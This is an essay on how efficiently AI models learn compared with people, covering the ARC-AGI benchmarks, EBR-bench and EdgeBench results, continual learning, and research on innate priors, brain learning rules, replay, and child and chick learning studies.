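Chollet tried to do this with a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The puzzles require only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and that a shape has an inside. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

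*On the Measure of Intelligence* presented the puzzles in 2019, and for the next five years language models grew but improved little on them. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, solved about 5%. The best contest entry that year reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to write out long chains of reasoning, solved 76%.

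In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet set up with the businessman Mike Knoop, released a harder set of puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. People take about five minutes to solve each one. Models improved quickly on these too, but the foundation came to doubt what the scores meant. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the successful ones. New puzzles may then closely resemble ones the model has trained on. The foundation believes something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote in its reasoning that green was 3 and magenta was 6. ARC's files use those numbers for those colors, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbers.

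### ARC-AGI-3

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

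The games avoid letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers tried to write a single program that solved both. They considered the games too similar if that program was less than half as long as two separate programs put together. Except on the easy opening levels, random play had to win less than once in 10,000 attempts. The foundation published only 25 of the games and made the 110 private ones harder and deliberately different.

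The score depends on how many actions a player needs on a first attempt, compared with people:

level score = (human actions / player's actions)²

If people need 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1% for the level. Squaring the ratio penalizes wasted actions more, so a model that takes twice as many actions as people do gets 25% instead of 50%. Later levels count for more. The table shows the calculation for one game with invented numbers.

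| Level | Weight | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% |

The weighted level scores add up to 7.09 out of a possible 15, so the model scores 47% for the game. To save money, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. By then, finishing the level could earn it at most 4%.

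The human baseline was at first set by the second-best player on each level. But in some games an uninformed early choice could rule out the shortest route, so one lucky player could set a standard that skill alone could not match. The foundation switched to the median player and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game. Together these changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

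The "median player" is the median among people who finished the level. The foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to try the games in San Francisco. It kept a game if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished it, and this is what it means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. ARC Prize published the records of 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145, or 42%, reached the end. All ten players finished one game, while only two of fourteen finished another. On the last levels, models are therefore compared with a small group of the more successful players.

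When the foundation launched the games in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.2%. The models could read the grids well enough. Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game when software from Duke University let it search its own history with code, but it stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that people could build the intelligence the models lacked into such software for games they had studied, but that this would not carry over to other games.

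### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of the private games in the standard set-up, where the model plays one turn at a time and carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored up to 99.9% when the foundation tested it with OpenAI's own system for long conversations, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses older parts of the conversation when it gets too long (compaction). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results and costs for six settings of how much the model reasons.

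| Reasoning setting | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

The amount of reasoning mattered a lot when Astra had only its notes, but hardly at all when it could keep its earlier work. So its main difficulty in the standard set-up seems to have been remembering what it had worked out. With reasoning turned off, Astra should have had little reasoning to keep, so much of the improvement in that row probably came from having the record of earlier turns.

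The 62.7% score is the fair one to compare with the March scores, because the models tested in March also had only their notes. It is still more than 100 times the best score from six months earlier.

In the run that scored 98.6%, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. Its notes were unusually compact. In one game it listed which cell to click for each operation and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", meaning it should lengthen one coloured mechanism to 3 and shorten another to 2. In a separate experiment, the testers let it run code, and it wrote a small program to find routes through a maze-like game, then added others for combat and for predicting patrols' movements.

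The organisers had expected people to stay ahead of machines in action efficiency, because they thought even a model that finished a game would have to explore much more than a person. ARC Prize now says that a leading model either fails to understand a game or, once it understands, plays about as efficiently as people do. The foundation does not regard Astra as human-level general intelligence. It points out that the games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

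Astra is still a big change from the systems that learned Atari games, such as DQN, which needed hundreds of hours of practice and new weights for every game. Astra played games it had never seen, using one fixed set of weights, and needed less experience of them than people did.

### A board game that takes practice

People usually spend less than ten minutes on an ARC-AGI-3 game. Epoch AI designed a longer test, EBR-bench, around *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based game about exploring a wilderness. The part of the game it uses has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours. Models play it ten times or more, and only the last few games count toward the score. They have access to the rulebook and can keep notes between games.

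Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that AI models did not improve over 30 games. Their scores stayed far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player had reached. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started with higher scores.

The models did worse because they lost cards too quickly and rarely experimented with their choice of deck. The player's deck is also the player's health and remaining time, because "fatigue" removes cards and the day ends when none are left. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and got fewer than eight rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round. The best deck may allow twice the score of the worst, but every model used a single one of the 32 broad deck types in at least half of its practice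 games. With a written guide containing an experienced player's advice, the models completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

Epoch AI then paid people to learn the game under similar conditions. It recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game from its researchers' personal and professional networks, and offered them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. Two dropped out. The best player so far has completed all 21 objectives. The average score is a rough guide to how people in general would do, because the group was small and drawn from the researchers' own networks.

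The company Generality Labs also audited the test. It praised the game but thought the set-up could hide an ability to learn. Models could carry lessons forward only through their notes and compaction, and they often left contradictions in their notes or filled them with anecdotes. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined both suggestions because it considers managing one's own notes part of the skill. But Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points more, or nearly three objectives, when compaction happened earlier.

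The auditors also suggested switching off notes or compaction to see how much each contributed to learning. Epoch AI thought switching off both would be impractical because models compact several times in each game. Instead, it compares a model's best result in the last two of ten games with its best result when it is given only two games. For people, it has to compare their last two games with their first two. This could exaggerate how much people learn, since they knew the early games did not count, although the recordings showed them trying from the start.

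GPT-6 Astra broke the test in another way, by exploiting one powerful card to get a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page on one of the test's designers. The card lets a player avoid most of the fatigue and travel problems. The best human player had found the same trick, so it was a legitimate discovery, but Epoch AI banned the card because it wanted to measure more than whether a model could find one trick. Leading models now score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best person.

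A model can score highly because it already knows how to play such games, so the gain from practice matters more here. By October, in one version of the test, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten games than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. In July the gains had been close to zero or negative. *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, a newer analysis by Ou, names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games. Opus 5.5 may be missing from that list because its October result came from only one version of the test. The comparison with humans in the title is based on 13 people playing one game, measured in a slightly different way.

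### Learning over a working day

Real work rarely has fixed rules and an obvious score. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, covers 134 longer tasks in software, science, office work, mathematics and games, which took experts 57 hours each on average. A model works on a task for at least 12 hours. It can test its work without limit, and from time to time it submits the work to a hidden judge that returns a score or comments.

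Progress on a single task is uneven, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, the best score so far closely follows the curve

S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway to it and β sets how steep the curve is. If β is 1, a model reaches three quarters of its ceiling after 3 × t_mid and nine tenths after 9 × t_mid, so each further improvement takes much longer than the one before. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 out of 100 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

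A model's best score can rise over repeated attempts through luck, without any learning. To separate the two, ByteDance gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts with no memory carried between them. The continuous run reached 43.0, while the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. Luck does not explain the difference, but some of it may come from saved work, since a model in a continuous run keeps its half-finished files as well as what it found out.

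Newer models also improve faster while working on a task. *EdgeBench* measured how much each model's score rose in two hours on 18 tasks where all the models started from similar scores. The gain grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and the general trend was a doubling every three months. A larger share of the later models' submissions beat their previous best. However, newer models may start with the same score but know more that becomes useful later, so part of this trend could reflect better pretraining.

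Many attempts still fail. In one run, a model had to reconstruct the first detection of gravitational waves from the original data. It raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over twelve hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by 0.1 points or more. ByteDance did not record experts' hour-by-hour progress on the same tasks, so *EdgeBench* can compare models with each other but not with how people learn.

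A smaller study did make that comparison. According to Fukai (2026), in *Guo ら*, a Japanese digest, Yingying Guo and colleagues had 32 students play 709 rounds of three competitive games and gave the same games to four AI agents designed to improve themselves. The researchers looked at how players chose their moves as well as who won. Most students gradually stopped taking the largest immediate gain and began to plan ahead, and 29 of the 32 improved on measures specific to each game. The agents improved only briefly and irregularly. Guo and colleagues think the agents reflected on their play often enough but failed to turn those reflections into lasting changes. This agrees with what Epoch AI saw in July but fits less well with the gains Epoch AI has measured in newer models since.

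### Is the gap closed?

A trained model can now learn a small, unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person, if experience is measured by actions in the game. It is therefore no longer reasonable to argue that these systems can only repeat what they have practised. In April 2026 *ARC-AGI-3* still argued that models' reasoning, unlike people's, was tied to subjects they had trained on. Astra makes that claim harder to believe, though outsiders cannot easily check how many similar games it practised on before the test.

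The question is harder to answer under Chollet's definition, because his formula also divides by priors. The ARC score counts only actions, on the assumption that no prior knowledge beyond core knowledge helps. But a player who has seen thousands of puzzle games knows designers' habits, such as introducing one mechanism at a time, even when the particular game is new. Astra had this advantage, as did some of the human players, but Astra had also been pretrained on trillions of tokens. People remain far more efficient when all of a learner's past experience is counted, although Astra now usually needs fewer moves to learn a new small game.

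Astra's play is also expensive. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. Human players were paid roughly $13 for each game they tried and $5 more for each one they finished. If they finish 42% of their attempts, as they did with the public games, a finished game costs about $35, a tenth of Astra's cost. This difference may not last long. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the $340 would fall to $26 in a year.

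The difference in energy is much larger. ARC Prize estimates that a brain would use 0.067 cents' worth of electricity on one game. Astra's price isn't directly comparable because it also covers chips, buildings and profit. But even if electricity made up only a hundredth of that price, it would come to $3.40 a game, about 5,000 times the figure for the brain.

### Notes in place of weights

Astra's weights do not change while it plays a game. It keeps what it learns only in its notes and preserved reasoning, and without them it would have to work the game out again. A person who learns a game changes physically and usually plays better the next week, even without taking notes. Researchers use the term continual learning for the corresponding ability in machines, which is to keep learning after the developer has released the system.

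Notes can replace some of this. They work well for facts and rules, such as where to click or which deck of cards to choose, but they take up space in the context window, and the model has to reread them each time. On 42 of the *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after twelve hours with a million-token window than with a 200,000-token one, although it could save files and notes outside the window in both cases. It is less clear how well notes can hold skills that people find hard to put into words. Engineers had a similar difficulty in the 1980s when they interviewed specialists to build expert systems.

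Developers could instead keep adjusting the weights, but new training tends to damage old skills. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to other digits and then trained it to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first. Developers can prevent this by mixing old examples with the new ones, but every update then requires more computation. They would also need to store separate weight changes for each customer, so that one company's private information does not affect another company's answers.

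Continual learning would also complicate safety testing. Developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but Epoch AI points out that a model that could learn well on the job might acquire such abilities afterwards. A model that kept good notes would raise the same problem, although people could read and delete the notes.

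## Why people and animals learn from less: the competing explanations

There are four main explanations for why people and animals need so much less experience than networks that start from random weights. Evolution may have given them a head start, brains may have better ways of learning, their experience may be more useful, or the usual comparisons may be unfair. These explanations can also combine, so no single advantage would have to be enormous. For example, three separate 37-fold advantages would multiply to the 50,000-fold difference in how many words a person and a language model learn from.

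### Evolution as earlier training

In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring in place at birth. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

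Natural selection favours inborn ability. Zador imagines two species that reach the same adult ability. One has 98% of it at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first loses fewer young and breeds sooner, so it should replace the second. Learning is the better strategy when the world changes too quickly for genes to adapt. A fruit-eating animal can inherit an interest in trees, for example, but has to learn where the local fruit grows. On this view, training a network from random weights has to replace both evolution and childhood learning, so comparing it with childhood alone is misleading.

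Developmental psychologists who study "core knowledge", such as Elizabeth Spelke, make a similar case for people. They hold that infants start with a few expectations, for instance that objects keep existing when hidden and can't pass through each other. In a 1985 experiment by Renée Baillargeon, Spelke and Stanley Wasserman, five-month-olds watched a screen swing backwards towards a box. They looked longer when the screen seemed to pass through the space where the box stood. The researchers took this as a sign of surprise.

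But a five-month-old has been awake for more than a thousand hours and could have learned this. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta trained networks to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, without building in any notion of an object. The networks learned to tell possible events from impossible ones, and did better than chance even when trained on a single week of video. This result weakens the argument that infants must inherit these expectations, though it doesn't show that infants learn them.

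Newly hatched chicks give cleaner evidence, because experimenters can control everything the chicks see. Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found that chicks with no previous visual experience preferred points of light that moved like the joints of a walking animal to points that moved at random. For human language, the best natural experiment comes from Nicaragua, where new schools brought many deaf children together in the late 1970s. The pupils had no common sign language and developed one, and younger pupils made its grammar more regular than the signing they saw. The younger pupils must have supplied some of that structure themselves, although it could have come from general habits of thought.

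Evolution can't have prepared anyone for programming or driving, so inherited priors can help with these only if they are very general. The video game experiments partly support this explanation. When familiar visual cues were hidden, players slowed down a lot but still needed far less practice than the trained system.

### How much a genome can hold

The usual objection to this explanation is that the genome is too small. Zador accepts the arithmetic and builds his theory around it:

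1. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.
2. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with more than 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections.
3. Naming the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹) ≈ 37 bits. A full wiring list would therefore need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.
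4. That is roughly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

*The data black hole at the center of AI* makes the same point with language models, whose weights take up terabytes. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, such as "connect to your nearest neighbours", which can wire any number of neurons.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much skill such rules can encode. The researchers used a small network as the genome. It took the labels of two neurons in a larger network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated this hundreds of times.

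For handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the genome had 1,973. A network built from this genome read 94% of the digits correctly before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. With a genome of 613 numbers, the figure was 79%. On small colour photographs in ten categories, a network built from a genome 92 times smaller than itself classified 76% correctly, compared with 89% for a fully trained network.

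These experiments are better evidence for inherited skill than for inherited learning speed. The photograph network started well ahead but then improved along the same curve as a network that began with random weights, so its inheritance only let it skip the early part of training. The digit genome slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. The photograph genome cut the training needed to read house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one, but directly copied weights helped just as much.

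The largest compression in these tests that preserved nearly all of the skill was about 3,500-fold, in a video game, far short of 600,000-fold. Shuvaev and colleagues also fed trained weights back into the genome, whereas animals can't pass on what they learn in this way. But a brain may not need every connection in a precise place, so 600,000 may greatly overstate the compression evolution had to achieve.

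The genome looks larger when compared with a person's experience of language. A person encounters about 200 million words by adulthood, or about 1.1 billion characters. If each character carries about one bit of information, because letters are partly predictable from context, the total is 0.14 gigabytes. Perhaps a tenth of the genome shows signs of being preserved by selection. That would be 0.075 gigabytes, about half as much as the language, and most of it builds parts of the body other than the brain or has other uses. The genome is therefore too small to hold a copy of what an adult knows, but it could still provide a valuable head start.

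### Inherited goals

Evolution could also have stored instructions for learning in the genome. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares the genome to the code that trains a game-playing program. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher, develops this idea in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He thinks AI researchers have neglected the loss function. Language models train on one simple loss, while evolution may have produced many, for different parts of the brain and different stages of childhood, which together would act as a curriculum.

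This theory has to explain how genes can attach goals to things that did not exist when they evolved. Marblestone borrows an answer from Steven Byrnes, which works roughly like this for a fear of spiders:

1. Older parts of the brain have crude detectors of their own. A small dark shape moving quickly towards the body triggers a flinch.
2. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens.
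3. This predictor draws on everything the person has learned about the world, including words. It therefore comes to respond to "there's a spider on your back", although no gene refers to that sentence.

The genome needs to encode only the detector and the mechanism for learning from it. The same mechanism could lead a person to feel shame about annoying an expert in a field that is only ten years old.

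Experiments with artificial rewards offer some support. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out that Agent57, which succeeded at Montezuma's Revenge where DQN had failed, also received rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. Inborn curiosity could help animals in the same way, but even with this reward, Agent57 learned far more slowly than people do.

Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces conflict on what is inborn. Yoichi Sugita reported in 2008 that such monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw them. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues found that monkeys raised this way looked mostly at hands and lacked the brain areas that normally specialise in faces. The second result suggests that even a skill as old and useful as recognising faces depends heavily on experience. According to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency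 gap*, Byrnes himself doubts that rewards explain much of the difference in efficiency, and thinks brains have a better learning algorithm.

### Learning rules in the brain

Backpropagation corrects a hidden neuron by multiplying the error at the output by the weights that lead there. A synapse has no obvious way to find out the strength of connections further along, so most neuroscientists doubt that brains use the method in this form. They look for local rules, which need only what is available at the synapse. The oldest is named after the psychologist Donald Hebb:

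change in strength = learning rate × activity of the sending neuron × activity of the receiving neuron

Neurons that are active together become more strongly connected. This rule alone would strengthen connections whether or not the activity was useful, so many theories multiply the change in connection strength by a third factor, such as the level of dopamine. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, notes that this closely matches how reinforcement learning systems compare a new target with an old estimate. At least one of the brain's learning signals therefore resembles a method machines already use.

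A local rule might still learn more from each example. In 2024 Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues described one in which neurons first settle into the activity that would produce the right answer, and synapses then change to make that activity more likely. In simulations of small tasks, this rule disturbed earlier learning less than backpropagation did and in some cases needed fewer examples. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that biological rules have to cope with slow, noisy cells that can't exchange detailed corrections. Chips don't have those problems, and the proposed alternatives generally do worse than backpropagation on large tasks. This is a good reason to doubt that any published rule is thousands of times better than backpropagation, but nobody knows the brain's actual rule, so it could still be.

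Byrnes expects the missing algorithm to be a form of reinforcement learning that plans with a learned model of the world. He points out that brains keep learning throughout life and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. In games, learned models greatly reduce the experience a system needs. Dreamer 4, a system from 2025, learned to simulate Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, and only 100 of those hours needed a record of which keys the player pressed. It then practised inside the simulation. It was the first system to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without playing the actual game during training, and it did better than imitation systems that had used 100 times as much data. Nobody has yet built a learned model that works this well across everything a language model deals with.

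Byrnes and his critic also disagree about how much computing is needed. Byrnes guesses that the right algorithm could be trained and reach human level on one consumer graphics card. His critic expects methods that need less data to need more computing, as most of them have so far. A method that greatly reduced both data and computing would be strong evidence for Byrnes.

### Replay and learning to learn

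Brains also replay past experience. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded neurons that fire when a rat is in a particular place. Neurons that had fired together while the rat explored tended to fire together again while it slept. Researchers later recorded whole routes being replayed at up to about 20 times their original speed. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues showed that interrupting the brain waves that accompany replay made rats slower to learn a maze.

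Even if a person replayed the day at 20 times normal speed through all eight hours of sleep, the 160 hours of replay would amount to ten extra passes through 16 waking hours. The real number is much smaller because replay comes in short bursts. In the language experiments with 100 million tokens, making 256 passes and averaging a large collection of networks reduced the amount of text needed about 12-fold. Repetition at the rate possible in sleep can't explain a factor of thousands, unless brains recombine memories in ways that teach them much more than the original events did.

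*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* suggests that fast learning may itself be the result of slow learning in an outer loop. In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built a small version of this. They trained a network for some 100,000 episodes on a series of tiny made-up languages, each with different word meanings. Given 14 examples from an unfamiliar language, the trained network could then interpret new instructions in it with about 80% accuracy, close to what people managed.

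The "better algorithm" explanation is hard to separate from the evolutionary one, because a learning rule that evolution has tuned to the world's regularities amounts to a prior about what there is to learn. The two explanations differ mainly in how widely the advantage should apply. A strong prior should help with problems like those our ancestors met, while a better general algorithm should also help with problems unlike those.

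### More useful experience

Children influence what they experience. Gopnik, in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, describes childhood as a protected period for trying a wide range of possibilities, before people have to pursue particular goals efficiently. The Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* likewise presents children as experimenters who act on the world to learn about it.

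A learner who chooses their own experiments can need far less data. Suppose a machine has a dial with 1,000 positions and a light that comes on above some unknown position. Someone who always tests the middle of the remaining range finds the threshold in ten tries, because each try halves the possibilities. Someone who only sees the results of random settings will usually need a thousand observations or more. In real problems, tests rarely halve the possibilities so neatly, and the learner has to know enough to pick a useful one.

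Infants seem to pick useful tests. In 2015 Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson showed 11-month-olds a ball that appeared either to pass through a wall or to float in the air. When given the ball afterwards, infants who had seen it pass through the wall tended to bang it, and those who had seen it float tended to drop it. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens need to move themselves to learn from what they see. They harnessed pairs of kittens to a carousel so that one walked and the other rode in a basket, with nearly the same view. Only the walkers developed normal visual control of their movements. But reinforcement learning systems also choose their own actions, and many still need enormous amounts of practice, so control over experience can't be enough by itself to make learning efficient.

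Teaching can help too. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues had American nine-month-olds play with Mandarin speakers for 12 sessions, about five hours in total. The infants kept the ability to distinguish Mandarin sounds that English lacks. Others who got the same material from a screen or loudspeaker showed no measurable learning. A live speaker may make the experience more useful simply by holding an infant's attention better.

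Children don't seem to need much deliberate instruction to learn to talk. Marisa Casillas and colleagues studied Tseltal Mayan families in Mexico, where adults spoke directly to young children for less than four minutes an hour. The children still reached early milestones, such as first words, at about the usual ages. In the BabyLM contests, networks gained little from seeing easier text first. Teaching probably matters more for skills such as algebra, where a sentence from a teacher can replace many examples.

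### Several senses, and people who lack one

A child hears words while seeing and handling the things they refer to. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calculates how much visual information that involves:

1. Each eye sends signals along about a million nerve fibres, at roughly 10 bits per second each. The second eye sees almost the same scene, so it adds only about 20%. The total is 12 million bits per second.
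2. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds in the first 12 years, which gives 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.
3. A training collection of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

By this measure the child receives 15 times as much information as the language model, which reverses the gap. Patel reaches the opposite answer, estimating that all of a person's sights and sounds amount to at most hundreds of billions of tokens. The number of bits from the eye is a poor measure of useful experience, since a child may look at the same kitchen for hours. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, cites research finding that people speak, play video games and solve Rubik's cubes at about 10 bits per second, a millionth of the rate at which the eyes send information.

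Patel and Byrnes both reply with the example of people who are blind from birth. The less information the other senses supply, the stronger this example is. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of the brain's sensory data is visual. If so, the essay's figure for vision implies that a blind child receives less than a sixth as much information as the model's training data contains. By the essay's guess, the other senses together supply about as much information as vision, so a blind child would still receive 15 times as much as the model.

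Blindness could still slow learning without limiting the intelligence a person eventually reaches. Erin Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 that blind toddlers' vocabulary was on average about half a year behind that of sighted toddlers, though this varied widely. That delay is tiny compared with a 50,000-fold gap. Byrnes extends the argument to deafblind people, but the evidence there is weaker because few people lack both senses from birth and many of those have other disabilities.

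Deaf children whose families sign learn language on a normal schedule. Deaf children who aren't exposed to sign language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, even though they can see and touch everything around them. Sensory data evidently can't replace language. Learning through several senses is therefore a better explanation of how a child learns the word "cup" than of general intelligence.

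### Giving people and networks the same task

Many striking comparisons are between an experienced person and a network that starts with random weights. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the gap disappears once we account for this and for differences in size, data and training goals. The best way to test this argument is to give both learners the same material.

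Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, invented three families of lumpy three-dimensional objects. They showed people 36 labelled training images of these objects six times, and tested them on 51 new images after each round. They put six networks through the same procedure. The networks had already trained on ImageNet, as a rough substitute for a person's years of seeing.

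| Learner | Training images correct | New images correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks, including AlexNet | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% |

The networks' figures are averages from their best rounds, and the people's are from the last round. On this task the networks needed no more labelled images than people did.

The networks learned in a different order from people, though. People did about equally well on training images and new ones throughout, with an average difference of 0.2 percentage points, compared with 5 to 26 points for the networks. The networks first learned details of the particular training images and only later learned features that worked on new ones. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet predicted how large this lag was.

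The study had only 12 participants, and Huber and colleagues excluded one who did better than chance from the start and four who showed no clear learning. Leaving out poor learners makes the human results look better, so it can't explain why the networks kept up. Choosing each network's best round did favour the networks. Most importantly, the networks had already trained on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. The result shows that a network with good priors can learn new objects from a few examples, but not that it acquired those priors efficiently.

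In *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, Lee and DiCarlo found a clearer human advantage. People learned to tell apart pairs of new objects shown from any angle, and came close to their best accuracy after about six images. None of the 1,932 models fully matched people, and the models fell short mainly after only a few examples. In these models, the network that described each image stayed fixed and only a simple final stage could learn. Huber's group let the whole network change, which may explain part of the disagreement.

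For children, the outcome depends on what they have to learn. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) showed six pairs of cartoon-like objects from a new category to 24 children aged five to seven, and named the category for one, three or all six pairs. In the harder version of the task, the paired objects also differed in irrelevant ways or shared a distracting colour.

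| Category defined by | Version | Pairs named | Children | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Easier | 1 | 100% | 53% |
| Size | Easier | 1 | 69% | 91% |
| Shape | Harder | 6 | 90% | 60% |
| Size | Harder | 6 | 48% | 100% |

Children expect a new noun to refer to a shape, which helps them learn shape words but makes size words harder, as a strong prior should. Each percentage comes from only about eight children. The network went through its examples 200 times and also received information the children did not, namely whether the two objects in each unnamed pair belonged together.

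### Chicks and head cameras

Controlled rearing allows a much fairer comparison, because researchers can digitally store everything a chick has ever seen. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raised chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, turning through a limited range of angles on a screen. In the second week, the chicks could approach either that object, shown from new angles, or an unfamiliar one. Most recognised the familiar object.

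The group then built the chambers in a video game engine, recorded what a chick moving around inside would see, and trained networks on those images alone. Convolutional networks and later transformers learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had. In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood concluded that the transformers did not need more visual data than the chicks. The networks did have help, because the researchers used a simple classifier trained on labelled images to read out their answers.

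A companion study the same year tested artificial agents without that help. The agents moved around the virtual chambers, learned by reinforcement learning with a built-in curiosity reward, and had to approach the right object. They came to prefer the familiar object, much as chicks do, but mostly failed to recognise it from new angles. Together these studies suggest that current networks can extract enough information from a newborn's visual input to recognise objects, but that learning to act correctly on that information without labels is harder.

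The closest equivalent for a human child comes from a head camera that one Australian boy wore at times between the ages of six and 25 months. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) used 61 hours of this footage, about 1% of his waking life. They trained a network to match 600,000 video frames with 37,500 transcribed remarks from the people around him. When tested on choosing which of four frames from the boy's video matched a word, the network was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, scored 67%.

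The network therefore learned some word meanings with no inherited knowledge of objects or language, from footage of only a small part of the boy's experience. But it learned mostly nouns, and the speech it received was already divided into written words. Its score fell to 35% on clean pictures of objects that it had not seen in the video. By 25 months, a typical child understands hundreds of words and recognises a ball in a new picture book.

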